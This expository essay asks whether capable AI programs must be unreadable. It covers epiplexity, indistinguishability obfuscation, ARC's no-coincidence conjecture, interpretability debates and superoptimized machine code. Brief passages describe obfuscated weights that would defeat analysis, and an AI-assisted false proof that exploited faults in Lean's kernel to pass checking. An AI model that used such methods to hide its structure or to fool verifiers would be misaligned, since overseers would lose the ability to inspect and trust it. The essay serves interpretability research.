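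Depth is defined using "nearly shortest" programs because a string's shortest program might be only a few bits shorter than one that prints it directly, yet take very long to run. It would be odd to call the string deep because of those few bits. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) therefore allows some slack, b. The depth of x at level b is the shortest running time of any program for x that can't be compressed by more than b bits. The paper proves that this measure can still be unstable. For some strings, one extra bit of slack reduces the depth from a quantity that grows faster than any computable function to a computable one.

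A winning program for a hard task is a natural candidate for great depth, because computing the program from its only known short description takes an enormous amount of time. But depth is hard to prove, because there may be a fast way to compute the program from a short description that nobody has found, and the program would then be shallow.

A string can also look random even though a short, fast program produces it. A pseudorandom generator runs quickly, so its output has low time-bounded complexity as well as low Kolmogorov complexity, but it looks random to an observer who lacks the secret key. Nearly all apparent randomness in a computer comes from such generators, including the random starting weights of many neural networks. Finzi and colleagues note that one common software library produces its kth random number by encrypting the number k, with the seed as the encryption key. A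 string that looks random may therefore have a short, fast description that is hard to find.

### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues (2026) introduced epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, to separate what a limited observer can learn about an object from what will always look random to that observer. None of the measures above does this. Depth is defined without reference to an observer, and time-bounded complexity is low for pseudorandom output that no efficient observer can predict.

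Take some source of data X and a time limit T. Among all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, let P be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. At the minimum, the first term is the epiplexity of X and the second is its time-bounded entropy. A stream of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that assigns equal chances to every outcome predicts the tosses as well as any other program, so almost all the bits are in the second term. The same is true of pseudorandom output for an observer without the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly the full length of the output and that its epiplexity is nearly constant.

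Nobody can search all programs for the minimum, so researchers estimate it by training neural networks. The network's loss is the number of bits of surprise per item, and the area between its loss curve and its final loss is a rough estimate of the length of P. This area is small if the network learns the data right away or never learns it, and large if the network improves steadily over a long time.

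One set of experiments used rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, one of 256 possible rules sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. Rule 15 gave data with little structure or noise, because the pattern is periodic. Rule 30 gave almost pure noise, which the networks never learned to predict. Rule 54 gave a good deal of structure, which they learned slowly, and some noise. The three rules are equally short, so the length of the generating program cannot be used to tell how much an observer has to learn.

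The program P in this definition is a best program under a limit, much like p*. If a short program can generate the data, the search argument also applies to P, so P has low Kolmogorov complexity however long it is. The comparison is less certain for natural data. Finzi and colleagues accept that a simulation of basic physics with a short description might in principle generate all the text and pictures in the world. They think no physical observer could carry out that computation, so any such observer has to treat the structure as real information.

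The theory is young, and its strongest existence proof so far gives an epiplexity that grows only with the logarithm of the data's size. The proof also relies on a standard assumption from cryptography. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), the methods for estimating epiplexity do not naturally give a signal that is quick to compute for each batch of training data, so developers can't simply train a network to raise or lower its epiplexity. Epiplexity also measures length, which leaves open whether a person could follow the program.

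### Why fast programs repeat themselves

Programmers make code faster by storing results that the program could compute. For example, a program may often need to count the ones in a 64-bit number. A loop that inspects each bit takes 64 passes, while a table with the answer for each of the 256 possible bytes reduces the work to eight lookups and seven additions. The table takes up 2,048 bits, all of which follow from a one-line rule. Unrolling a loop has a similar effect. The programmer writes a print command ten thousand times instead of using a counter to repeat it, which saves the time spent updating and checking the counter. Chess programs commonly include tables of perfect play for endings with few pieces. These tables follow from the rules of chess but would take too long to recalculate during a game.

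All of this is redundancy in Kolmogorov's sense, and time pressure creates it. In an experimental example, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of a cellular automaton, rule 54, after 64 steps, either directly or in 16 stages of four steps each. A network with enough computing power can apply the rule repeatedly, which takes a very short program. Below a certain amount of computation, the direct networks did better than the step-by-step ones by learning longer programs. These probably contained shortcuts based on moving patterns called gliders and on what happens when gliders collide. Above that amount, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the estimated program length dropped. Such shortcuts are not especially obscure, since people also use gliders to follow these systems when they cannot work through every cell. Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden drop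 as uncommon, and expect that more computation will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

The redundancy may be easy or hard to detect. A compressor such as gzip would easily detect the repetition in ten thousand identical print commands. It would probably not detect the pattern in a table of square roots, though a mathematician would recognise it. Both could fail to find any pattern in a table of results that each took a week to compute.

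When memory is also scarce, the best program should mostly store results that are slow to compute, because an entry it could recompute in a few steps takes up space that could hold one that would take a million steps. Slow results are also the most likely to look random to anyone with little time to analyze them. This argument is plausible, but it is not a proof. Someone studying the code could still recompute entries that the agent could not, because they have months and the agent may have only a second to act.

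Some tasks have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967, in the speedup theorem that Wyeth cites. For any computable standard of improvement, such as reducing 2^s steps to at most s, there is a yes-or-no task for which every program that solves it can be replaced by one that is faster by that standard on all but finitely many inputs. The replacement can be improved in the same way, and so on without end.

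The theorem has limited bearing on capable machines. Blum built the tasks specially for the proof, and no practical task is known to behave like this. Each improvement may also begin only at larger inputs than the last, perhaps far larger than any a machine will process. Most importantly, for any fixed n and T there are finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best. The theorem does suggest that the design of p* might never stop changing as n and T grow, so readers would have to start again with every new generation of hardware. But it gives no reason to think that any of these designs would look like noise.

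### The perfect chess player

The scoring program in the chess example needs perfect moves, and a very short program can provide them. *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes one, based on a theorem by Ernst Zermelo. The program builds the complete tree of possible games and marks every finished game as a win, loss or draw. It then works backwards to the start, giving each position the best result available to the player whose turn it is. The program can be explained in a paragraph, and on a large enough computer it would never lose a game that it could win or draw.

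Nobody could run the program, because the number of possible move sequences in chess grows exponentially. White has 20 possible first moves, and there are 400 possible sequences after Black replies and 8,902 after White moves again. Nobody could follow the program's play either. A spectator who knew the code by heart still couldn't say why it had moved a rook, except that every alternative led to a worse result somewhere in the tree. *An Analogy for Interpretability* suggests that the giant table of positions and moves, which no brain can hold, is what really beats the opponent. The table has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program generates it, provided that a simple rule settles ties, such as taking the alphabetically first of several equally good moves. If the program chose among them at random, the table would also contain those random choices, and its complexity would be high.

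The solver is only partly legible, because its method is easy to explain but its moves are almost impossible to predict. Someone who understands the method still knows that the solver will never draw or lose from a won position, and that it has no aim apart from the result of the game. Guarantees like these may be more useful than predicting the next move to a person deciding whether to rely on a machine.

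The best chess program of a billion bits would be harder to read than the solver. Chess has more than 10^44 legal positions, too many for the program to store in a table, and a trillion steps would not be enough to search the full game tree. It would have to use whichever combination of partial search, stored knowledge and shortcuts scored highest. A few thousand bits would still describe it completely, as the winner of a search over all programs within these limits, but that description would not help anybody understand a single shortcut. Low complexity doesn't provide an explanation here, just as high complexity didn't rule one out for Legg's predictor.

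### Whether hidden structure can stay hidden

So p* may have plenty of structure that a limited reader never finds. Cryptographers can hide structure deliberately with an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but reveals as little as possible about how it works. The version they study most is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have equal size and identical behaviour, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient observer can tell which it was. This holds even if one program was clearly written and the other tangled, so whatever made the clear one easier to read cannot show in the result. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concludes that if someone obfuscated a network's weights like this, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless.

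In 2020, cryptographers first showed how to build this kind of obfuscation from well-founded assumptions, but it still takes extremely large amounts of storage and computing time. A 2017 implementation took 23.5 minutes to obfuscate a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all ones. The obfuscated program was 11.6 gigabytes, over ninety times the memory of the billion-bit agent. *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence* (Shi, Ma and Dai) contrasts provably secure constructions, whose size grows as a power of the original program's, with designs whose size grows only slightly faster than in proportion. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much overhead is unavoidable. The cryptography group behind PSE's *Machina iO* lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more among its aims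 for 2026 and reports that its roadmap is 10% complete.

An obfuscated program is larger and slower than the original, which is a reason to doubt that the best program for fixed hardware would be obfuscated. Wherever memory and time are valuable, the original scores higher, unless the task rewards concealment, for example because rivals can read the agent's code. Because programs can be obfuscated, however, no efficient method can expose the structure of every program. A method of reading AI systems therefore has to rely on some property of the programs that training or search produces.

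### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that striking behaviour always has an identifiable reason. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. If 11% of the digits of π were threes, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits, here meaning networks of simple logical operations.

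The circuits take 3n bits to 3n bits and are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about a 2^(−n) chance of producing such an output, so we would expect about 2^n of them to do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

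The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and meets two conditions. For every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation whose length grows at most as a power of the circuit's size, so the explanation may be longer than the circuit. For 99% of random circuits, V accepts no explanation. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. If the conjecture is true, standard set theory can probably neither prove nor disprove it, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance.

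Whether p* succeeds by luck depends largely on how large the task is compared with the program, because an exhaustive search tries so many programs that some may succeed by chance. Suppose the task is to answer a thousand yes-or-no questions that follow no pattern. A random program has a 1 in 2^1000 chance of getting them all right, so a great many of the 2^1,000,000,000 candidates will. There may be no reason for the winner's answers except that the search selected for them. In the chess task, however, even the luckiest of 2^1,000,000,000 players choosing moves at random would beat the average by only about one position in 10^18. If p* played well across 10^44 positions, luck could not explain it, and the no-coincidence principle would lead us to expect a reason inside the program.

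That reason might still be useless to a person. ARC wants explanations that a computer can use, for example to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. It does not look for explanations that people can understand, because it considers it unsafe to assume that the important structures will be understandable. The conjecture also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the explanation, so it can be true even if programs can be obfuscated. An obfuscated circuit may have a good explanation, made up of the original program and the random choices used to disguise it, but only the person who disguised it has that information.

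The conjecture is open, and most work on it concerns how to state and strengthen it. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that a weakened version implies much stronger ones, given an additional assumption. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version for neural networks. They show that wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. In such a network, it would be an outrageous coincidence if no input in a large set gave an output with only negative numbers. Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the original conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may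 be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of a random MLP, a basic neural network made of successive layers, from its weights. This takes less computation than running the network on many sample inputs. Trained networks are harder because they contain structure that the calculation would have to account for. ARC's best guess is that the structure of a network like AlphaZero could be a series of programs, starting with the short one that trains it, followed by a longer one that runs faster, then one that is longer and faster still. These programs would be points on the curve of time-bounded complexity. ARC admits that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example, and that continued failure on simple ones would be a serious warning.

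To get around obfuscation, ARC proposes to watch networks during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. That would not help with p*, because an exhaustive search tests each program whole instead of building it up in steps. Its records would contain scores but no history of how p*'s structure formed.

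## Arguments over whether a capable agent could be built to be legible

An engineer can try to design a legible agent instead of accepting whatever program a search or training run produces. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether such an agent could also be capable. Their arguments are mostly informal, and most concern how much a capable agent has to know and how it learns, with little reference to compression.

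### Facts about tyres

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained on Twitter about AI systems made of inscrutable matrices of billions of numbers, and doubted that humans could align them. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked in 2025 what the alternative was supposed to be. He argued that if programmers wrote facts such as "tires are usually black" into the source code, with all their exceptions, the code would itself be inscrutable. An algorithm that learned these facts might be short and clear, but a fairly simple algorithm also produced the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, an early large language model.

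Byrnes also considered whether fewer weights would help. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a system with 175,000 weights would have fewer than nine per word to cover its meaning, its grammar and everything people know about the thing it names. Legg's theorem requires complexity only of predictors that must handle very strange sequences, but Byrnes's argument applies even to systems that only have to handle the ordinary world.

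The argument is convincing about size but less so about legibility. Suppose a huge team of programmers wrote a chatbot by hand, in tidy Python. It would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a routine that counts syllables for verse, and a long list of facts such as "penguins live in Antarctica". If someone changed that entry to Canada, penguins would appear in the chatbot's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. Anyone could look up the entry on penguins, even though the whole program would take more than a lifetime to read.

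Nobody has built this chatbot, and it may be impossible, but it suggests a way to test whether complicated contents make a system unreadable. If researchers could change one fact in one place in a capable learned system, and exactly the right conclusions changed with it, then its complicated contents would not have made it unreadable. Building a broadly knowledgeable system from a few hundred thousand bits would disprove the claim about size.

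### Restricting how the program is built

One reply to Byrnes is that inscrutability comes from how an agent is built. Engineers who need a secure and complicated product usually restrict how they build it, because securing a finished product of unknown design is much harder. For example, programmers can easily keep backdoors out of code they write themselves, but would struggle to show that a program from the internet has none.

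The Collatz conjecture shows that a very short program can be hard to analyze. It concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 5, repeating this gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A program that applies the rule until it reaches 1 needs only a few lines, but nobody has proved that it always stops. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on open problems, lists a computer-checked proof from September 2026 of a partial result, that at least a fixed share of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. Unrestricted training could fill a network with small processes like this one, so the proposed remedy is to use only methods that never create them.

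A small restriction on how a program is written can sometimes guarantee something about its behavior. For example, a program that repeats a step "at most 10,000 times" instead of "until you reach 1" will certainly stop. But one pass through a neural network also always finishes, because it takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications, and the network is still inscrutable. A restriction guarantees only the property it was designed for, and designing one requires stating that property precisely, which is harder for "the program does not deceive its users" than for "the program stops."

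People also have to trust whatever enforces the restriction. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted. According to skybrian's excerpts from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof was invalid and exploited a fault in Lean's kernel, the core that does the final checking. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the fault was reported. The fault could have let Lean accept a proof of any statement, according to its release notes (Lean 2026). A separate checker did not have the same fault, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both checkers by using a different fault in each. A kernel is about as favourable a case for trust as there is, since it is built to be trustworthy and experts can read its code.

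The case for restriction would be weaker if every restriction strong enough to support useful proofs made systems far less capable than unrestricted ones of the same cost. Experience so far is not encouraging. In the 1990s, hand-written rules fell behind statistical methods in computer vision and language processing. The networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote directly showed a similar pattern, doing well at Breakout but badly at handwritten digits. However, few people working on rule-based systems were trying to prove their systems safe, so those failures are weak evidence of how far a serious attempt would get.

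### Legible formats and legible goals

A more modest hope is that people could understand the form in which a learner stores its knowledge, even if it stores a billion concepts. Each concept would be a data structure of a known type with a known job, and a reader could look one up when it mattered. Some small systems work like this. Brenden Lake and colleagues built a program that learns handwritten characters by assembling them from pen strokes. They chose the possible parts, so the program builds what it learns from pieces that people recognise.

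Byrnes doubts that this legibility would survive at the scale of general intelligence, where the learner has to form its own concepts for everything from tyres to etiquette to choosing a method in algebra. A uniform format isn't enough by itself. A list of a billion entries, each stating that one numbered node connects to another with a weight of 0.034, has a clear format, but readers can't tell from it what the nodes represent. The hope of keeping an agent legible would fail if, as the learner's vocabulary grew, even readers who knew the format well could no longer tell what new entries referred to.

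Others would accept an opaque model of the world as long as the goals were legible. In AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, one part predicts what will happen and another supplies the reward to maximise. A goal can be short even though the world is complicated. A machine that knows more than people do will have some knowledge they can't follow, so legible goals may be the most anyone can ask for. Early plans for a provably friendly AI relied on legible goals. Researchers would write the goals into a simple first version and prove that it would preserve them each time it rewrote itself, so that people could trust the final version even if they couldn't read it.

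But a goal has to be defined using the machine's own concepts. An instruction to protect people, for example, relies on the machine's concept of a person, which designers can't easily find or check if they can't read the world model. That concept might match the human one in ordinary cases but differ in extreme ones, which a powerful agent may bring about. Strange beliefs can also make a machine behave unexpectedly even when its goal is fully legible. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might come to believe that it lives in a simulation, and that the operators will make real paperclips if it does something bizarre.

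Language models make the separation harder because their knowledge and decision-making are mixed in the same weights. This mixing comes from current training methods, and other designs keep a separate world model and value function. Researchers could test whether the separation is real by replacing the value function in such an agent. If the agent kept pursuing its old aims, training must have stored some of them elsewhere, and a legible value function would offer little protection.

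### Whether matrices are the problem

Yudkowsky's complaint suggests that some other kind of AI would be easier to read. Logical rules and causal diagrams are the usual candidates. Wentworth (2022) disputes this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, using a standard textbook diagram. In it, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The calculations would be the same if random strings replaced "rain" and "sprinkler", so the diagram looks clear only because of its labels. With different labels, the same diagram could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep.

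Wentworth argues that interpretability is the work of connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and that labels only make this work look finished. A node named "tree" might not respond reliably to trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking what a neuron responds to. Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because unlabelled neurons make our ignorance obvious.

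This is a good argument against trusting labels, but a comment on the essay points out that its title claims too much. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, the first is clearly easier to interpret. That difference stops mattering if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. So the argument depends on how large the alternatives become on broad tasks, and it would fail if a causal or logical model matched a neural network on such a task with far fewer parts. Labels are also sometimes unnecessary in small cases. The two AI models that translated Astra's Breakout network worked out from its weights what its units tracked.

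The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued in 2023 that matrices may be the most readable option available for building general intelligence. Neurons in brains, the other known route, fire at irregular times and are hard even to measure. A matrix is a file that anyone can copy, and its operations happen in a fixed order. On this view, models are hard to interpret because of their subject matter. Text can describe anything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so any system that predicts it as well as GPT-4 does would have complicated representations, whatever it was made of.

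The comparison with brains is weak, since evolution never selected brains for being easy to read and may have favoured networks of neurons because small changes can improve them. The claim about subject matter is easier to test, because it implies that systems that predict the same text equally well should be about equally hard to read. Two networks with the same accuracy but very different legibility would show that structure matters as well. Training methods that force most of a network's connection weights to zero are one way to produce such a pair.

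Critics of 1a3orn's argument also noted that neural networks have problems of their own, such as superposition, in which features share neurons. A complicated subject doesn't obviously require superposition. Training can produce something much messier than the task requires, as it did with the Breakout network.

### Concepts that any learner would find

There is also a case that greater capability makes an agent more legible, because a better learner is more likely to find the concepts that people already use.

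Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the best-known version of this argument. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone outside it needs only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, to predict nearly all its effects on them. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have small summaries like this, that many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that people's everyday concepts are among them. If all three claims are true, a capable machine will have something close to our concept of a tree.

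A simple example shows why learners might converge. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 2,000 times. Either half of the record is enough to identify the coin almost with certainty. A learner is given the first 1,000 tosses and keeps a memory M of everything in them that helps to predict the rest. Given M, the two halves are independent, because any remaining connection between them would be useful information missing from M. But the coin's identity can be calculated from either half. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so M must determine which coin was drawn. Every learner that predicts this record as well as possible must therefore store the coin's identity, whatever the learner is made of.

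The calculation shows what information a good learner has, but not how the learner stores it. M might contain a single bit for the coin, or it might spread that bit unrecognisably across thousands of numbers. The real world also has far more regularities than a bag of coins, and a machine with better instruments and a larger memory than ours could use summaries that people have never needed. The hypothesis would be weakened if two very different systems predicted the world equally well but their internal concepts could not be translated into each other. If the machines' concepts matched each other but not ours, only the third part of the hypothesis would fail, but legibility depends on that part.

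Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a broader conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak version is that people can understand most of it. They say interpretability research could not succeed unless the weak version is true, but they don't argue for either version, and they leave defining the class of systems to future work. They also separate the concepts that a machine uses from those that a person understands. People can learn some of the machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort and good teaching. The rest, called alien concepts, affect what the machine does, but nobody can translate them into human terms.

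The principle resembles the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise allow the human reader sufficient time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools. A person who worked through GPT-3's weights at one multiplication per second would need about 5,500 years to produce one fragment of a word. Good explanations are meant to avoid that kind of labour, but the principle sets no limit on how long they may take to learn. It could therefore be true of a system that nobody could understand in a practical amount of time.

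They also reject the noise argument's assumption that understanding is just compression. A zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand, so an explanation has to compress in a way that helps someone understand. How good it must be depends on its use. An explanation of 90% of a system's behaviour might be enough to steer it roughly, but would not be reassuring if the dangerous behaviour were in the remaining 10%.

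Explanatory optimism is hard to refute, because a reader's failure to understand something may only mean that nobody has explained it well. A convincing counterexample would have to be a concept whose removal made the system's performance collapse, and whose application capable people still couldn't predict after long training with the best available teaching. Several such concepts in one system would be a serious problem for the weak principle, and a single concept, if important enough, would refute the strong one.

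### Thinkers that change how they think

Kaarel, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2025 that a capable thinker has no fixed structure that people could learn once and for all. Designers often picture a permanent framework that fills up with content, such as a set of deduction rules that gradually adds theorems or a world model that gradually adds objects, and they hope that understanding the framework will be enough. Kaarel thinks such a system will almost certainly either need more computing power than would fit in the galaxy to get anywhere interesting, or succeed by inventing new ways of thinking, which its designers don't understand.

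The reason is that new concepts become tools for further thinking. A mathematician who learns about probability can then use it to reason about prime numbers or networks. Writing and the scientific method changed human thought in the same way. After enough of these inventions, most of the useful work depends on things that were not in the original design. Someone who knew only that design would struggle to explain the later thinking, much as a physicist who knew the laws of nature and the position of every atom on the early Earth would struggle to explain elephants.

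Even a small, unchanging object can be much easier to specify than to understand. A cube is easy to define, but few people immediately see that its 24 rotations correspond exactly to the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals. An agent that keeps rebuilding itself is much harder to understand, because readers have to understand what it will become.

The legible programs described so far fit this dilemma. Legg's predictor and the perfect chess player each have a fixed structure that can be explained in a paragraph, but both are far too slow to use. Astra's Breakout network is fast and legible, but it can only play Breakout.

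Kaarel is less certain about the strongest form of the claim, and does not rule out that some fixed, well-understood set of ideas could prove Fermat's Last Theorem with a galaxy's worth of computing. Kaarel also accepts that there is pressure towards order, because a cleanly organised mind is easier to improve, reuse and control. This matters to a machine that modifies itself as well as to people trying to read it. But a machine might find its own organisation clean even if people did not.

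A system with a fixed, fully understood method that proved important new theorems with competitive efficiency would refute Kaarel's argument. The neural networks that now prove theorems can't settle the question, because nobody fully understands their methods. Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't show that people couldn't keep up with a capable machine. Scientists never finish understanding their field, but they keep up with one another by learning new concepts as these appear. If a machine's readers could do the same, they could follow its thinking despite its lack of a permanent structure, though their work would never end. Whether they could depends on how fast the machine invents important concepts and how fast people can learn them, and Kaarel's argument doesn't establish either rate.

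### A curve that rises and then falls

Capability might help legibility up to a point and harm it afterwards. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, attributes this view to Olah, who was then leading an interpretability team at OpenAI, while warning that the account is Hubinger's own interpretation. It takes the form of a curve of interpretability against the strength of the model:

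1. Very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient states how much one input affects the answer.
2. Somewhat stronger models are confusing, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes.
3. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisper and more like ours, so legibility rises.
4. Beyond human ability, the concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien, and legibility falls.

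This would reconcile natural abstractions with alien concepts, since each would apply to a different range of ability. It also explains Olah's optimism about near-future systems. He imagined studying every neuron, if necessary, to turn a whole network into code that people could understand, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel.

The evidence for the rise is that Olah found InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate one. InceptionV1 has about a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet, according to its designers, so the more compact and more capable network was also the more legible, which is the opposite of what the noise argument would lead us to expect. This is also a problem for Olah's explanation, because a network with far fewer weights did not obviously have more capacity to express concepts. The better design of its layers may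 have mattered more than its capability. The evidence is also one person's judgement of two networks with different designs, and the fall at the end of the curve was a guess about machines that did not yet exist.

Hubinger suspected the fall in legibility would depend on the reader. Legibility might level off or keep rising if people had help from AI systems that grew stronger along with the models being studied. That is plausible, but the curve would then measure something different, because people would be relying on an assistant's account of concepts they could not grasp themselves. They would also need some way to check the assistant.

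Researchers could test both halves of the curve with chess, because programs have been stronger than the best people at it for decades. They could take a series of networks with the same design, from beginner to far above world champion, and give the same readers equal time with each. The readers would then predict what particular units respond to and which move the network will choose in new positions. If Olah is right, their accuracy should peak near the strength of the best human players. It would be evidence against the rise if accuracy fell steadily from the weakest network to the strongest, and against the fall if it kept improving beyond world-champion level.

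## Optimal machine code found by search

A computer can find the best version of a very short program by trying every candidate. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a tool that does this for machine code, the basic instructions that a processor carries out, such as adding one stored number to another. A superoptimizer searches sequences of these instructions for the shortest or fastest one that does a given job. Its results are a direct test of whether optimal code is unreadable, at least for programs short enough to search.

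### How the search works

The user supplies a working program, and Massalin's tool looks for the shortest one that gives the same outputs:

1. Generate every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, from a chosen subset of the processor's instructions.
2. Skip any program containing a sequence that a shorter one could replace. For example, an optimal program never copies X to Y and then straight back from Y to X.
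3. Run each remaining program on a few test inputs, and reject it if any output is wrong.
4. Print the first program that passes, and stop.

The search tries shorter programs first, so the first correct program it finds is also the shortest that those instructions allow. Test inputs make the search practical because nearly all wrong programs fail them immediately. An earlier version instead compared complete logical formulas for each candidate and the original program. It checked only about 40 programs a second and could find programs of at most three instructions, while the version with test inputs checked 50,000 a second. For a function that returns the sign of a number, the first three tests were −1,000, 0 and 456. These eliminate any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input unchanged.

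Passing the tests does not prove that a program is correct, so Massalin also checked the results by hand, and had not yet found a wrong one. The method therefore relied on a person being able to understand optimal programs.

### Four instructions for the sign of a number

The sign function returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A standard compiler turned it into nine instructions. Most programmers would need eight, using comparisons and jumps, and clever ones could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction program with no comparisons or jumps.

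The program uses two storage locations in the processor, d0 and d1. The input x starts in d0, and d1 can start with any value. The program also uses the carry, a single bit that becomes 1 when an addition overflows or a subtraction borrows. Negative numbers begin with a 1 in binary, so doubling a negative number moves that 1 into the carry.

| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
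| Add d0 to itself | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
| Subtract d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| Replace d0 by 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 |
| Add d1 and the carry to d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

After the second instruction, d1 is −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise. The third instruction is there only for its side effect of setting the carry when x is not zero, and the program never uses the number it leaves in d0. The last instruction doubles d1 and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 for negative x, 0 + 0 for zero and 0 + 1 for positive x.

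Massalin calls the logic "really convoluted", but explains it in a paragraph about as long as this one. The explanation omits one awkward input, −2,147,483,648. Doubling it in a 32-bit location gives zero, so the third instruction has nothing to negate. That instruction still sets the carry, but only because the carry left by the second instruction makes it borrow. A reader could easily miss this and still predict every answer correctly.

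The optimal program is harder to read than the compiler's, which follows the definition case by case, but a programmer needs only a few more minutes to understand it. This example is a weak test of the noise argument, because a 64-bit program is too short for the incompressibility proof to establish anything about it.

### Idioms that recur

On a different processor, the Intel 8086, the shortest sign program has three instructions. It works almost the same way as the four-instruction version, but a single instruction replaces the first two. Anyone who understands the longer version can quickly understand this one.

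Massalin found that similar ideas kept appearing in optimal programs for different tasks. The pair of instructions that extracts the sign also appears in the program for absolute value. The programs for finding the smaller and the larger of two numbers share another trick. To find the smaller of X and Y, the program calculates X − Y, replaces the result with zero unless Y is larger, and then adds Y, again without a jump. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such idioms that programmers could combine into optimal or nearly optimal programs.

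The longest program the superoptimizer produced has 18 instructions and converts an eight-digit decimal number to binary. Each decimal digit in the input occupies four bits, so the digits 4 and 7 together are stored as 4 × 16 + 7 = 71. To convert this to 47, the program isolates the 64, shifts it three places right to get 8, and subtracts that 8 from 71 three times. This removes six times the first digit, so 4 × 16 becomes 4 × 10. The obvious method would be to multiply the first digit by ten and add the second. The eight-digit program first applies the subtraction method to four pairs of digits at once, then combines the pairs into groups of four digits and those groups into the final number.

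This is encouraging, since a program more than four times as long as the sign function takes only slightly longer to explain. But the tool found the program's three stages separately, and the boundaries between them are clear partly because a person chose them. A single search might have found a shorter program that blended the stages together.

Massalin could not run that search. Each additional instruction multiplies the number of candidates. Searching for programs of 12 instructions took several hours, and the practical limit was about 13. Cox (2008) thought such tools were perhaps more useful to compiler writers as amusement than for saving time, though programmers had used one to remove jumps from a widely used compiler's output.

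### Searches that cannot try everything

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) describes STOKE, a system that gives up the guarantee of finding the best program in order to handle longer ones. STOKE makes random changes to a program, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two. It keeps a change if it lowers a score that combines the number of wrong output bits with the estimated running time. It also keeps some changes that make the program worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. A theorem prover then checks that the result is equivalent to the original.

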